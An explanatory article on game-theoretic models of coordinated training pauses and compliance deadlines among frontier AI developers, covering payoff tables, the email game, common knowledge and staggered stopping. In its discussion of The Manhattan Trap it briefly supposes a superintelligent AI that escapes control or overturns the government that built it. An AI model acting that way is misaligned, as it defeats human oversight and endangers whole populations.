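# Coordinated timing of compliance deadlines and pauses among frontier AI developers

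## Pauses, deadlines and why a developer's choice depends on its rivals

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that any of them could in theory slow down at any time, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Coordinated timing is meant to avoid this by having the companies agree in advance when each will stop or slow some activity, or by when each will meet a safety requirement. As of early December 2026, no frontier developers were known to have paused together. Some had proposed it, some had paused separately, and several of their leaders had publicly agreed that a slowdown would be good.

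A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, and it matters which activity stops. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Internal use is work with the model by the company's own staff and software agents, often before the public sees it and often on the next model. Release makes the model available to customers. A company can halt one of these and continue the others. For example, the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model, reported in Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), applies to pretraining. A company that holds back only its releases can keep getting further ahead in private.

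The right activity to stop also depends on where the danger comes from, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modelled in two ways. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes from development itself, so once the leading firm stops, no further risk arises and everyone keeps earning from what they have already built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that a model stays dangerous for as long as its capability is ahead of safety research. A pause in training would then leave the existing risk in place until safety research catches up.

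Developers who want to act together can fix the moment in several ways:

- A common date is one calendar date for everybody: all developers stop new pretraining runs on 1 March.
- A trigger is an event or a measurement: all developers stop when any model passes an agreed test of its ability to carry out a cyberattack unaided.
- Staggered deadlines differ by party, by duty or by jurisdiction, as in the European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages over several years.

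With a common date, each developer has to judge only whether the others will keep to it. If the obligation instead starts when a specified event occurs, each developer must also judge whether everyone will agree that the event has happened and learn of it at about the same time. With staggered deadlines, the first developer to comply accepts the disadvantages of restraint before it knows whether the rest will follow.

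### A pause game with numbers

Suppose several developers must each decide whether to pause training, without seeing what the others decide. The numbers below represent everything a developer cares about, both profit and safety.

| The developer | All the others pause | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| pauses | 4 | 0 |
| races | 3 | 2 |

A joint pause is the best outcome for everybody. It does not follow that a developer should pause. Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that all the others will pause. Pausing then earns 4p on average, because it earns nothing if anyone races. Racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is the better choice only if

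4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to 3p > 2, or p > 2/3. Two thirds is the required belief in this game, the lowest probability of the others' acting at which acting is worth it. A developer that is 60 per cent sure of its rivals should race, since pausing earns it 2.4 and racing 2.6.

A two-thirds chance that every rival pauses is harder to reach with four rivals than with one. If the four decide independently and each pauses with probability q, the chance that all four pause is q⁴, so q has to be a little over 90 per cent for that chance to reach two thirds. If each rival is 80 per cent likely to pause, which most people would call fairly reliable, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent. Two assumptions make this requirement strict. The first is that a single racing company ruins the pause for everyone, which is doubtful if that company is far behind. The second is that the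 rivals decide independently. If all four would respond to the same announcement in the same way, the probability required of each can be much closer to two thirds.

Deciding whether to pause is a coordination game in which each developer wants to pause if enough others do, but not otherwise. The game has two stable outcomes, everyone pausing and everyone racing, because in either case no developer can gain by switching on its own.

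Suppose instead that a developer that races while all the others pause earns 5 rather than 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because a few months' lead would win it most of the market. Pausing is then better only if 4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), which is impossible because it requires the probability p to exceed 2. A developer that is certain its rivals will pause does better by racing (5 against 4), and so does one that is certain they will race (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer prefers the joint pause to the joint race but has a reason to break the joint pause. Shared timing alone cannot solve this, because racing earns a developer the most when all the others pause.

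The change from one game to the other is gradual. If T is the reward for racing alone, the required belief is 2/(6 − T). This is 80 per cent at T = 3.5 and about 95 per cent at T = 3.9, and from T = 4 upwards no degree of confidence is enough. When T is just below 4, companies are still in a coordination game but can find it almost as hard to pause as if they were not.

### Which game the developers are in

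Nobody can look up whether the real reward for racing alone is nearer 3 or 5. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. That may be right, but the answers would fit a prisoner's dilemma nearly as well, since a joint pause beats a joint race in both versions of the table and an executive in either has reason to advocate one. The two versions differ in what a company does once its rivals have stopped, and being willing to advocate a pause doesn't show what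 the company would do then. Some pressures also raise the reward for racing alone. ABC News mentioned the potentially record-breaking share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were working towards, and a White House that does not want to lose the American lead over China.

Published analyses disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as one (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone while the other races loses security, and both end up doing less safety work than would be best for the world. This conclusion depends heavily on leaving out the risk of a disaster that strikes both countries, which the paper omits on the grounds that defeat by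 a rival is the more immediate danger. Without that risk in the formula, a pause has little benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing and objects that racing brings dangers of its own, may bring smaller rewards than its advocates think, and makes the opponent more likely to race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to artificial superintelligence, AI that would overpower any military, is a coordination game, which it calls a trust dilemma. If such a system could start a war, escape control or overturn the government that built it, a state that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to build one. In the paper's example of how this can fail, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards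 the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too, so a trust dilemma can still require a great deal of trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The type of game may also depend on the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters catch the stag only if they all take part. The same companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over pretraining and a stag hunt over safety tests before release.

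*Racing to Ruin* is more useful here than most papers because the type of game in it depends on quantities that people can debate. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest version, a firm's profit grows at one rate as its own technology advances and shrinks at another as its rival's technology advances. Further development by whichever firm leads carries a constant risk of an event that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the rates were, to invent figures, 5 per cent growth and 2 per cent shrinkage a month, a firm whose rival had stopped could raise all its future profits by 5 per cent with another month of development. It would therefore continue unless the monthly risk of losing them all was above 5 per cent. If both firms raced, each firm's profits would grow by the difference, 3 per cent a month, so both would do better racing than stopping together unless the risk was above 3 per cent.

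The formulas therefore give three cases. When the monthly risk is under 3 per cent, firms that care only about profit would rather race together than stop together, so from their own point of view there is no dilemma. Between 3 and 5 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 5 per cent, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to stop if the other does, but a firm that stops alone gives up profit and still faces the danger from its rival's work.

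Five per cent a month is roughly 45 per cent a year. On these figures, a purely profit-seeking firm would have to be very worried about disaster before a shared date could help it, and the faster profits grow with capability, the more worried it would have to be. For firms that also count the harm to everybody else, a lower risk would be enough. Fudenberg and Koh make the same observation about their model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a disaster costs firms only their profits.

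In some models the risk is private, meaning that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an early model based on evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Developers choose between safe and unsafe work over several rounds, and only the unsafe ones risk a disaster, in which they lose what they have gained. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also uses a private risk. In any single round of its game, unsafe play earns more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each where two safe players earn 1. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair once the chance of disaster exceeds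 about 13 per cent. A private risk can thus create a dilemma, but it leaves out the most important reason for restraint in the Fudenberg and Koh models, which is that a disaster caused by one developer also harms its rivals.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can slow down, speed up again and watch each other. Firms are "pacing" when they advance no faster than safety research does. When the risk is low, lasting joint pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by leaving it. When the risk is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. In one example, two level firms earn 0.40 for each unit of current profit if they pace together and about 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead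 earns 0.3396 if it slows while its rival keeps racing, against 0.3448 if it races at once. That 1.5 per cent loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although they could gain 16 per cent by pacing together.

### What timing can and cannot change

In a coordination game, knowing that its rivals intend to pause is not enough for a developer, because their intentions depend on what they expect it to do, and so on what they think it expects of them. Suppose five chief executives each receive a private letter saying that all five companies will stop training on 1 March. Each knows the plan but not whether the other letters arrived, and a cautious one might keep training for that reason alone. If all five instead hear the plan on the same call, each also knows that the others heard it, and knows that they know this. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone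 knows it, and so on without end.

Timing friction is anything that stops the parties from acting or reacting at the same moment. For example, messages may arrive late, clocks may not match, or one company's board may meet in March and another's in May.

Better timing can make a developer more confident that its rivals will pause. In the first version of the pause game, a public date that raises p from 60 to 70 per cent leads a developer to pause instead of race. Better timing can also shorten the time a developer spends pausing while the others race. If the numbers in the table are monthly earnings, that developer gives up 2 every month until the others join it, so a one-month gap costs far less than a one-year gap.

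Timing also affects how fast the others respond to a breach, which can matter even in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that breaks a joint pause earns 5 a month until the others notice and 2 a month once they have all gone back to racing, compared with 4 a month under the pause. If the others react quickly and the race has no known last month, the breach may leave the developer worse off. The deterrent here is the prospect of retaliation, which a common date does not provide.

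Changing the date cannot lower the payoff for racing alone from 5 back to 3. That takes a fine, a law or something else that makes racing alone less valuable. *The Manhattan Trap* counts a public promise as a weak device of this kind, since a party that breaks its word loses credibility. The paper also discusses conditional commitment, a promise to act only if named others act too. If such a promise truly binds, the rival can no longer race while the other party pauses. It can choose only between pausing together, worth 4, and racing together, worth 2, so it will pause in either version of the game. This works only if each company can see whether the other has stopped and can resume before the other gains much from cheating.

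## How sure developers must be that the others will act at the same time

Even if all developers want a joint pause in training, they still have to let each other know that it is happening. Messages can get lost or arrive late, and developers work in different time zones. Several models from computer science and economics show that these problems can prevent a joint pause altogether, even when every message happens to get through.

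### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the oldest of these models in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together, to be proved unsolvable. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, tell it as a story about two divisions of an army camped on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both divisions attack at once, they win, but if only one attacks, it loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

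General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn". He does not know whether it has arrived, and he knows General B will not attack without it, so B has to send back an acknowledgement. B then does not know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, and he knows A will not attack without it, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never reach a point at which both can attack.

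To prove this, suppose that some plan works, and take the working plan that needs the fewest deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan guarantees that the two attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message never reaches him. A plan with one delivery fewer would therefore also work, which contradicts the choice of plan. This argument doesn't rule out a plan with no deliveries, but under that plan B never hears of the attack.

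These generals insist on certainty, which no company has about its rivals. Halpern and Moses point out that if the messengers are reasonably reliable, the generals can easily design a plan under which the second will very probably attack whenever the first does. If each messenger had an even chance of getting through, the first general could send ten, and all ten would fail only about once in a thousand times. So the problem might seem to go away once the parties settle for being fairly sure.

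### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that it need not. His electronic mail game can be adapted to two developers, A and B. Half the time, A's tests show that further training is dangerous. The payoffs are then those of the first pause game, in which a developer must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pause before it does better by pausing too. Otherwise there is no danger, and each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

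Only A sees the test result. If it is bad, A's computer automatically emails B's computer, which automatically confirms, and A's computer confirms the confirmation. This continues until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability e, here 10 per cent. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to pause.

1. If A sees a good result, it races.
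2. If B has received nothing, either the result was good (50 per cent) or it was bad and the email went astray (5 per cent). The chance of danger is only 1 in 11, so B races.
3. Suppose A saw a bad result, sent its email and got no reply. Either the email went astray, with probability e, or it arrived and the reply went astray, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that A's own email was the one that failed is e/(e + (1 − e)e), which simplifies to 1/(2 − e) and is always above one half. At e = 0.1 it is 0.53, which leaves 0.47 that the email arrived. If it did not arrive, B is racing, by step 2. So even if B would certainly pause on receiving the email, A is only 47 per cent sure of B, which is less than two thirds, and A races.
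4. Suppose B received the email, confirmed it and got nothing more. By the same calculation, B puts 0.53 on its confirmation having gone astray. In that case A is in the position described in step 3 and is racing, so B races.

The same reasoning applies to A after it receives B's confirmation, and to every later message. Both developers still race after twenty messages have been delivered, even though both know about the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many more levels.

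More reliable email would not help. If only one message in a thousand were lost, an exchange would run to a thousand messages on average, but a developer that got no reply would still think it slightly more likely that its own message had been lost than that the reply had. Better email makes both losses rarer but barely changes their relative likelihood.

Making it less harmful to pause alone does help. If a developer that paused while its rival raced had a payoff of 1.2 instead of 0, the required belief would fall to 44 per cent, and A could pause after one unanswered email, when it is 47 per cent sure that B received it. Stopping the confirmations also helps. Steiner and Stewart (2010), in *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning*, note that if the players of Rubinstein's game can send only a fixed number of messages, their beliefs come close to common knowledge as failures become rare.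 If A sends one email and the rules allow no reply, A is 90 per cent sure that B has it, which is enough to pause, and B knows on reading it that A has seen a bad result. They can then pause together 90 per cent of the time when there is danger. With one compulsory reply the figure falls to 81 per cent, because both emails have to arrive, and with endless replies it falls to zero.

Another solution is to have a mediator send the news. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. How rarely depends on the payoffs. If a mediator wrote separately to two developers and each letter had a 90 per cent chance of arriving, a developer that received its letter would be 90 per cent sure that its rival had too. With five developers, the same reliability would not be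 quite enough, because all four of the other letters would have to arrive. Meetings among some of the parties are no substitute for telling all of them at once. Stephen Morris, an economist, found in *Faulty Communication* (2002) that coordination among more than two players can still fail if they meet publicly but never all together.

### Messages that arrive late

A message that is certain to arrive can also disrupt coordination if nobody knows when. In Steiner and Stewart's example, two parties gain by acting together only if conditions are right. B knows the conditions from the start, and A learns them at a random date. If the two never communicate, they can coordinate by waiting, because after a long time each is confident that A has learned the conditions and that the other is confident of this too.

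Now suppose that when A finds out, it sends B a single undated message, which takes one or two periods (say, months) to arrive, with equal probability. A finds out in May and the message reaches B in June, but for all A knows, it will not arrive until July. If B got it in July, B would think A might have found out only in June. If A had found out in June, A would think B might not hear until August. Every two steps of this reasoning move A's discovery a month later, so however much time has passed, the reasoning eventually reaches a case where A has not found out yet. The parties therefore never get close to common knowledge, even long after the message arrives. The problem arises because B expects a message, whether or not A has sent one.

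When B can learn the conditions without A's message, this failure occurs only if messages travel fast compared with the rate at which A learns. If messages are slow, B gives little weight to not having heard from A and eventually becomes confident that A knows. When B can learn the conditions only from A's message, the failure can occur even if messages are slow. A warning sign that one developer finds in its own laboratory is closer to this harder case.

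Writing the date on the message breaks the chain. If the message is dated May, B knows when A found out, and by July A knows that B must have it. Steiner and Stewart prove that dated messages preserve common learning, which means coming close to common knowledge over time, if every message eventually arrives and the parties exchange only a fixed number of them. Dates may not be enough if the confirmations never end and very long delays are fairly common. A party still waiting for a reply then always has a serious doubt about whether its last message has arrived, so the argument of the mail game applies again.

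Halpern and Moses use exact common knowledge and reach the same conclusion about dates. If an undated message arrives either immediately or a day later, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another day, so the parties never reach common knowledge. If the message instead says when it was sent, and both parties read the same clock, it is common knowledge one day later that the message was sent.

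### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Companies that want to pause training for three months do not need to stop in the same second. Halpern and Moses define several states of knowledge that are weaker than common knowledge, each enough for a kind of joint action with less exact timing.

| State of knowledge | What the parties can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | act at the same instant | a shared clock, or a delay whose exact length everyone knows |
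| Common knowledge within a window | act within, say, a week of each other | delivery to everyone within that week |
| Eventual common knowledge | all act sooner or later | certain delivery, with no time limit |
| Timestamped common knowledge | each act when its own clock shows an agreed time | delivery to everyone before that time |

The effect of a timestamp depends on how well the parties' clocks agree. If the clocks always agree, timestamped common knowledge is the same as common knowledge. If they are never more than an hour apart, it amounts to common knowledge within an hour. If each clock is certain only to show the agreed time at some point, it amounts to eventual common knowledge.

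Reliable delivery is still necessary when timing is looser. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that the two generals could attack within a week of each other if every message were sure to arrive within the week, but not if messages may disappear. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may disappear, no plan can guarantee even that the second general will eventually attack after the first.

For a pause, certainty that rivals will eventually stop is of little use, since they may still take a year to do it. With a one-week window, the first developer to stop would lose only about half a unit in the pause game, assuming its payoffs are monthly.

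### Why a published date can work

Announcing something publicly can matter even when everyone already knows it. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses use, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes. If the father had told each child privately, neither could ever have worked it out, because Alice would not have known that Bob had been told, and Bob would not have known that Alice had.

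Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may fail, sending them cannot create common knowledge that would not have arisen without them. But if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any messages. Dates work the same way, so if developers agree in January, all on one call, to stop pretraining on 1 March, no message has to get through on 1 March itself.

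If a trigger event starts the pause, developers have to learn of the event while the race continues, and relying on private emails would put them back in Rubinstein's game. They could avoid most of this problem by having an outside body publish the result and agreeing beforehand that the pause starts a fixed time later, such as fourteen days after publication, so that they all have the same date.

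### Clocks that do not match

Strictly, even a public announcement doesn't create common knowledge, because no two listeners take it in at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses consider it safe to ignore this if the parties will never observe anything that could contradict the assumption that they heard it together. *Co-operation and Timing* (Morris 1995) describes a situation in which tiny differences in timing do matter.

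Each of N players has its own clock, and the clocks started at slightly different moments. No player can see the others' clocks or actions. At every moment, a player can choose to work, in which case it loses c but gains k if all the others are working too. It therefore works only if it thinks the chance of that is at least c/k, the required belief in this game. Suppose that five players plan to start at noon. When a player's own clock shows noon, all the others have started only if its clock is the slowest of the five, which has a probability of one fifth. If the required belief is higher than that, the player waits a little. The others do the same, so nobody starts at noon. The same argument then applies to any slightly later starting time.

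Morris proves that if c/k is greater than 1/N, where N is the number of players, nobody ever works in any equilibrium, however small the difference between their clocks. If the clocks match perfectly, the players can all work from the beginning. In the pause game, the required belief is two thirds, which is already greater than 1/N with two developers, so the pause would fail with only two.

The result assumes that Morris's players choose afresh at every instant and cannot see each other. Developers can influence both conditions. Morris notes that a player would gladly commit in advance to starting early, since it might work alone for only a moment. A company makes that kind of commitment when it signs a contract in January not to train in March. Morris also concludes that coordination in the real world relies on people responding to what others do.

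Morris also sketches a version closer to a trigger, in which working becomes worthwhile only after some random moment and each player receives a message about it a little later. When there are many players, they cannot use the messages to start together, because each thinks it was probably not the last to hear. They may still be able to ignore the messages and start at a set time, depending on how likely it is that working will be worthwhile by then. For developers, that would mean choosing a date by which they all expect a pause to be worthwhile, though they might then stop too early or too late.

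*Coordination, timing and common knowledge* (Morris, 2014) compares research on players who have different information with research on players who cannot all move at once. Morris argues that timing frictions affect coordination in much the same way as differences in information. His 2013 working paper with the same title explains this by defining an event as "effectively known" to a player if he knew of it when he last had the option to change what he was doing. If a company's board sets its training plans on 3 March and hears of a rival's pause on 10 March, the pause is not effectively known to the company until the board can meet again. Until then, the company behaves as if it had heard nothing.

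### Whether people reason like this

People can arrange to meet for lunch with a couple of emails. Rubinstein's explanation, as Morris reports it, was that people with limited powers of reasoning treat many levels of knowledge as if they were common knowledge. After twenty confirmations, the argument for racing has about twenty steps, and few executives would follow it to the end. This explanation is weaker after one unanswered email, when the argument takes only a step or two. Morris does not think it would help the players in his own example either, because even if they all decided after a while to act as if their clocks matched, each would still have only a 1/N chance of being the last to start.

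Experiments support parts of both positions. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) summarises earlier laboratory work on the stag hunt. Players struggled to reach the better outcome without communication, but reached it regularly when each had to send a free message first. People can therefore avoid racing together even when it is a possible outcome. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several versions of the mail game itself, including versions by the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which players choose whether to send messages or have to pay for them. They found no general support for that theory's predictions.

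How people learn about a joint opportunity affects whether they coordinate. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) varied how participants learned what they stood to gain from a risky joint choice. More of them attempted it when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or each learned them separately. This is hard to explain if people treat any shared information as common knowledge. People probably coordinate better than the complete collapse in Rubinstein's game suggests, but public announcements still work better than private messages. Companies with billions at stake may also follow the chain of reasoning further than volunteers in a laboratory.

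### What a pause notice would have to state

A public statement that a slowdown would be good, of the kind several leaders of AI companies have made, can make an opinion common knowledge, but it does not tell anyone when to stop. A notice that did so might read:

> From 00:00 UTC on 1 March until 00:00 UTC on 1 June, the five companies named below will do no pretraining. Each will confirm this once, in writing, to the body named below by 10 February. On 15 February that body will publish all five confirmations or announce that the pause is off.

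The start needs a time zone as well as a date, because the result for timestamps depends on how closely the clocks agree. The two weeks between publication and the start leave time for slow readers and for boards that have to meet. Halpern and Moses make the same allowance in their dated message by choosing a time late enough to cover both the longest possible delay and the largest difference between the clocks.

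Each company learns from the list of parties whose behaviour it has to predict. In Morris's model, every added player lowers the chance that all the others have started. All the companies should see the same list in the same place, because separate meetings among some of them can fail in the way *Faulty Communication* describes.

Each company should confirm only once, because in an open-ended exchange of replies, as in the mail game, any missing reply gives a company a reason to race. If the companies send their confirmations to one body that publishes them together, none has to wonder whether the others received its own. Publication shows only that the companies have promised to pause.

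Every general knows what an attack is, so none of these models covers how to specify the activity, but developers might not agree on what a pause is. If one company reads the notice as covering all training and another reads it as covering only release, both can have common knowledge of the text and still do different things on 1 March.

Morris's argument applies to the end date as well as the start. If clocks differ, a player near the end will suspect that somebody has already stopped cooperating and will want to stop a little sooner. A shared calendar removes that worry in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a known end date is harmful. Every developer gains by racing in the final month, because there is no later cooperation left to lose, and since they all expect this, they have no reason to hold back in the month before.

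## Waiting for others and moving at staggered times

Developers' training runs end at different times, so pausing on a common date would force some to abandon a run that was nearly finished. It may be easier for each to stop when its own run ends. Whether staggered stops help or hurt a joint pause depends largely on whether a developer can choose its place in the order. The relevant models come mostly from economics, where they describe firms, investors and workers. None of the papers applies them to AI developers, so their use here is an analogy.

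### The cost of stopping one after another

Suppose five developers agree not to start new pretraining runs after their current ones, which end on 1 March, 1 April, 1 May, 1 June and 1 July. A developer is exposed in any month when it has stopped and at least one rival is still training. The first to stop is exposed for four months, the second for three, and so on, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 developer-months, compared with none if all five stopped on the same date.

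If the payoffs of the first pause game are treated as monthly earnings, a developer earns 2 a month when everyone races, 0 when it pauses while another developer races, and 4 in a joint pause. With a joint pause from 1 July to 1 October, the five developers fare as follows, compared with racing throughout.

| Run ends | Months exposed | Change before 1 July | Change during the joint pause | Total |
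|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 4 | −8 | +6 | −2 |
| 1 April | 3 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| 1 May | 2 | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| 1 June | 1 | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| 1 July | 0 | +1 | +6 | +7 |

The last developer has a net gain even before July, because in June it earns 3 by racing while all the others pause. Together the five gain 11, but the developer that stops in March loses 2 and would do better to refuse. It gains only if the joint pause lasts longer than four months or the others compensate it. Exposure also rises quickly with the number of developers. If n developers stop at one-month intervals, their exposure totals n(n − 1)/2 developer-months, which is 45 for ten developers.

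A common date also has drawbacks. If all five stop on 1 July, the four whose runs end earlier can keep training until then, for the same ten developer-months in total. That is a poor exchange if the training itself is the danger. If all five stop on 1 March, nobody trains for longer than planned, but four must interrupt a run.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

In the example, the training schedule determines the order in which developers stop. If they can choose when to stop, each has a reason to wait for the others to stop first.

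The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled this problem in 1985 as firms deciding whether to switch to a better technical standard. A firm gains more from switching if the others switch too. If the firms have the same preferences and know it, they all switch. But if each is unsure how much the others want the new standard, they may all keep the old one even though every firm would prefer to switch. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

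Two developers can both be willing to join a pause and still keep racing. In a simple example, each can stop in March or April and cannot restart until the pause ends. Each is willing to pause jointly but sees only a 40 per cent chance that the other is. If one stops in March, a willing rival will follow in April and an unwilling one will keep racing. A joint pause is worth 4 to each developer, pausing alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 2. Ignoring the month spent paused alone before a willing rival follows, stopping first is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is less than racing, so neither developer stops.

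If each developer thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to be willing to stop, stopping first is worth 2.4, which is better than racing. But a developer that expects a willing rival to stop first does better by waiting, because it can follow if the rival stops and race if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. Each would therefore rather go second, and if both wait, the pause never starts.

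Farrell and Saloner later studied switches that have to be gradual. Firms that adopt the new standard early bear most of the burden of being temporarily incompatible with everyone else, much as the developer that stops in March bears most of the exposure.

Firms may wait even when they know each other's preferences. Gale (1995), in *Dynamic coordination games*, models firms that can each invest once, at any date. An investing firm pays a fixed cost and then earns an income that rises with the share of firms that have invested, so the earliest investors lose money until enough others join them. Every firm sees when the others invest, and delay does not benefit the firms as a group.

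The model applies to five AI developers if stopping training takes the place of investing and a pause benefits them only once all five have stopped. One equilibrium is for all five to stop at their fifth opportunity. If one of them stops at the first opportunity instead, the other four still stop at the fifth, so the early one gains nothing and is exposed for four periods while the others keep training. No developer has a reason to stop early, although all five would be better off if they all did. Gale treats the length of a period as the time the firms take to react to one another. This equilibrium therefore delays the pause by four weeks if developers can react weekly, and by a year if they can change their plans only once a quarter.

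Gale proves that the delay has a limit, which shrinks towards zero as developers react faster. Once four developers have stopped, the fifth gains by stopping immediately. Once three have stopped, either of the remaining two can stop and get the other to follow within a period, so neither will wait long. Applying the same reasoning back to the first developer limits the total delay. In one set of equilibria, however, the delay grows in proportion to the number of players, and with enough players there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever moves.

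Gale notes that these outcomes are only possible, since other equilibria have little or no delay. For a broad class of equilibria, long delay becomes the only outcome when there are very many players who lose something by moving first, cannot coordinate perfectly, and see only how many others have moved, not which ones. Each player then thinks its own move will hardly affect the rest. Five companies that can see which of the others have moved are in a better position, so slow reactions are probably a bigger obstacle for them than their number.

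In one version of the model, an investment earns nothing until a period after the firm makes it, by which time the others have had a chance to respond. Every firm then invests at the first opportunity. Firms that invest later also lose their first period's income, so a firm gains nothing by following instead of leading. In the original model, firms wait because following has an advantage. That advantage is large in the five-developer table, where the developer that stops last ends up 9 ahead of the one that stops first.

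### Moving in a fixed order

Staggering can help if each party has a fixed place in the order and everyone can see what earlier parties did. Suppose the five developers decide one at a time, on five consecutive days, whether to pause for the next three months. Each decision is public and final, and the days are close enough together that exposure doesn't matter. The payoffs are the same as in the first pause game. We can find the outcome by working backward from the last developer's decision.

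1. If the first four have paused, the fifth earns 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so it pauses. If any of them has raced, it earns 0 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it races.
2. The fourth knows this. If the first three have paused and it pauses too, the fifth will follow and it earns 4. If it races, the fifth will race as well and it earns 2. It pauses.
3. The third and second developers reason in the same way.
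4. The first therefore knows that pausing will lead to a joint pause, worth 4, and that racing will lead to a general race, worth 2. It pauses, and all the others follow.

When the developers decide simultaneously, each has to be at least two-thirds sure that all the others will pause. When they decide in sequence, nobody has to guess, because each developer either sees what a rival has done or can work out what it will do. Gale credits the economist John Bryant with the idea that sequential decisions may solve coordination problems. The argument holds only if the order is fixed. If firms can choose when to move, they compete for the best position, and a firm that delays may simply be trying to go later.

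The argument fails if the last developer gets a payoff of 5 by racing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, because it will then race even after the other four have paused. The fourth developer foresees this and races, and so does every developer before it.

Suppose that the others don't know whether the fifth developer earns 3 or 5 by racing alone, and put the chance of 3 at r. If the first three have paused, the fourth earns 4r on average by pausing. If it races, the fifth will race in either case, so the fourth earns 2. It therefore pauses only if r is above one half, and the same is true of the developers before it. If r is 40 per cent, all five race, even if the fifth would have paused had the others done so. The uncertainty still does less harm than it would if all five decided at once, when r would have to be above two thirds. The threshold is lower here because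 a developer that races early can't hope to be the only one racing.

Choosing the order in which developers decide can also reduce the problem. Only the last developer can race while all the others are pausing. If an earlier one races, those after it will race too, and it earns only 2. So even a developer that would earn 5 by racing alone will pause if it has to decide first and the others are sure that the last one will pause if they do. With these payoffs, the developer whose willingness to pause is least in doubt should decide last. This works only if decisions are final, because otherwise a developer tempted to race alone would gain by starting again once the last one has paused.

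Developers can decide one after another and still pause at the same time. *On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design* (Pan, 2024) compares two ways of collecting irrevocable commitments over several rounds. In one, any party may commit in any round. In the other, an organiser assigns each party a round. In both, everyone sees earlier commitments, and payoffs depend only on the parties' final choices. The paper assumes that parties gain from each other's participation and that seeing more commitments never makes anybody less willing to commit.

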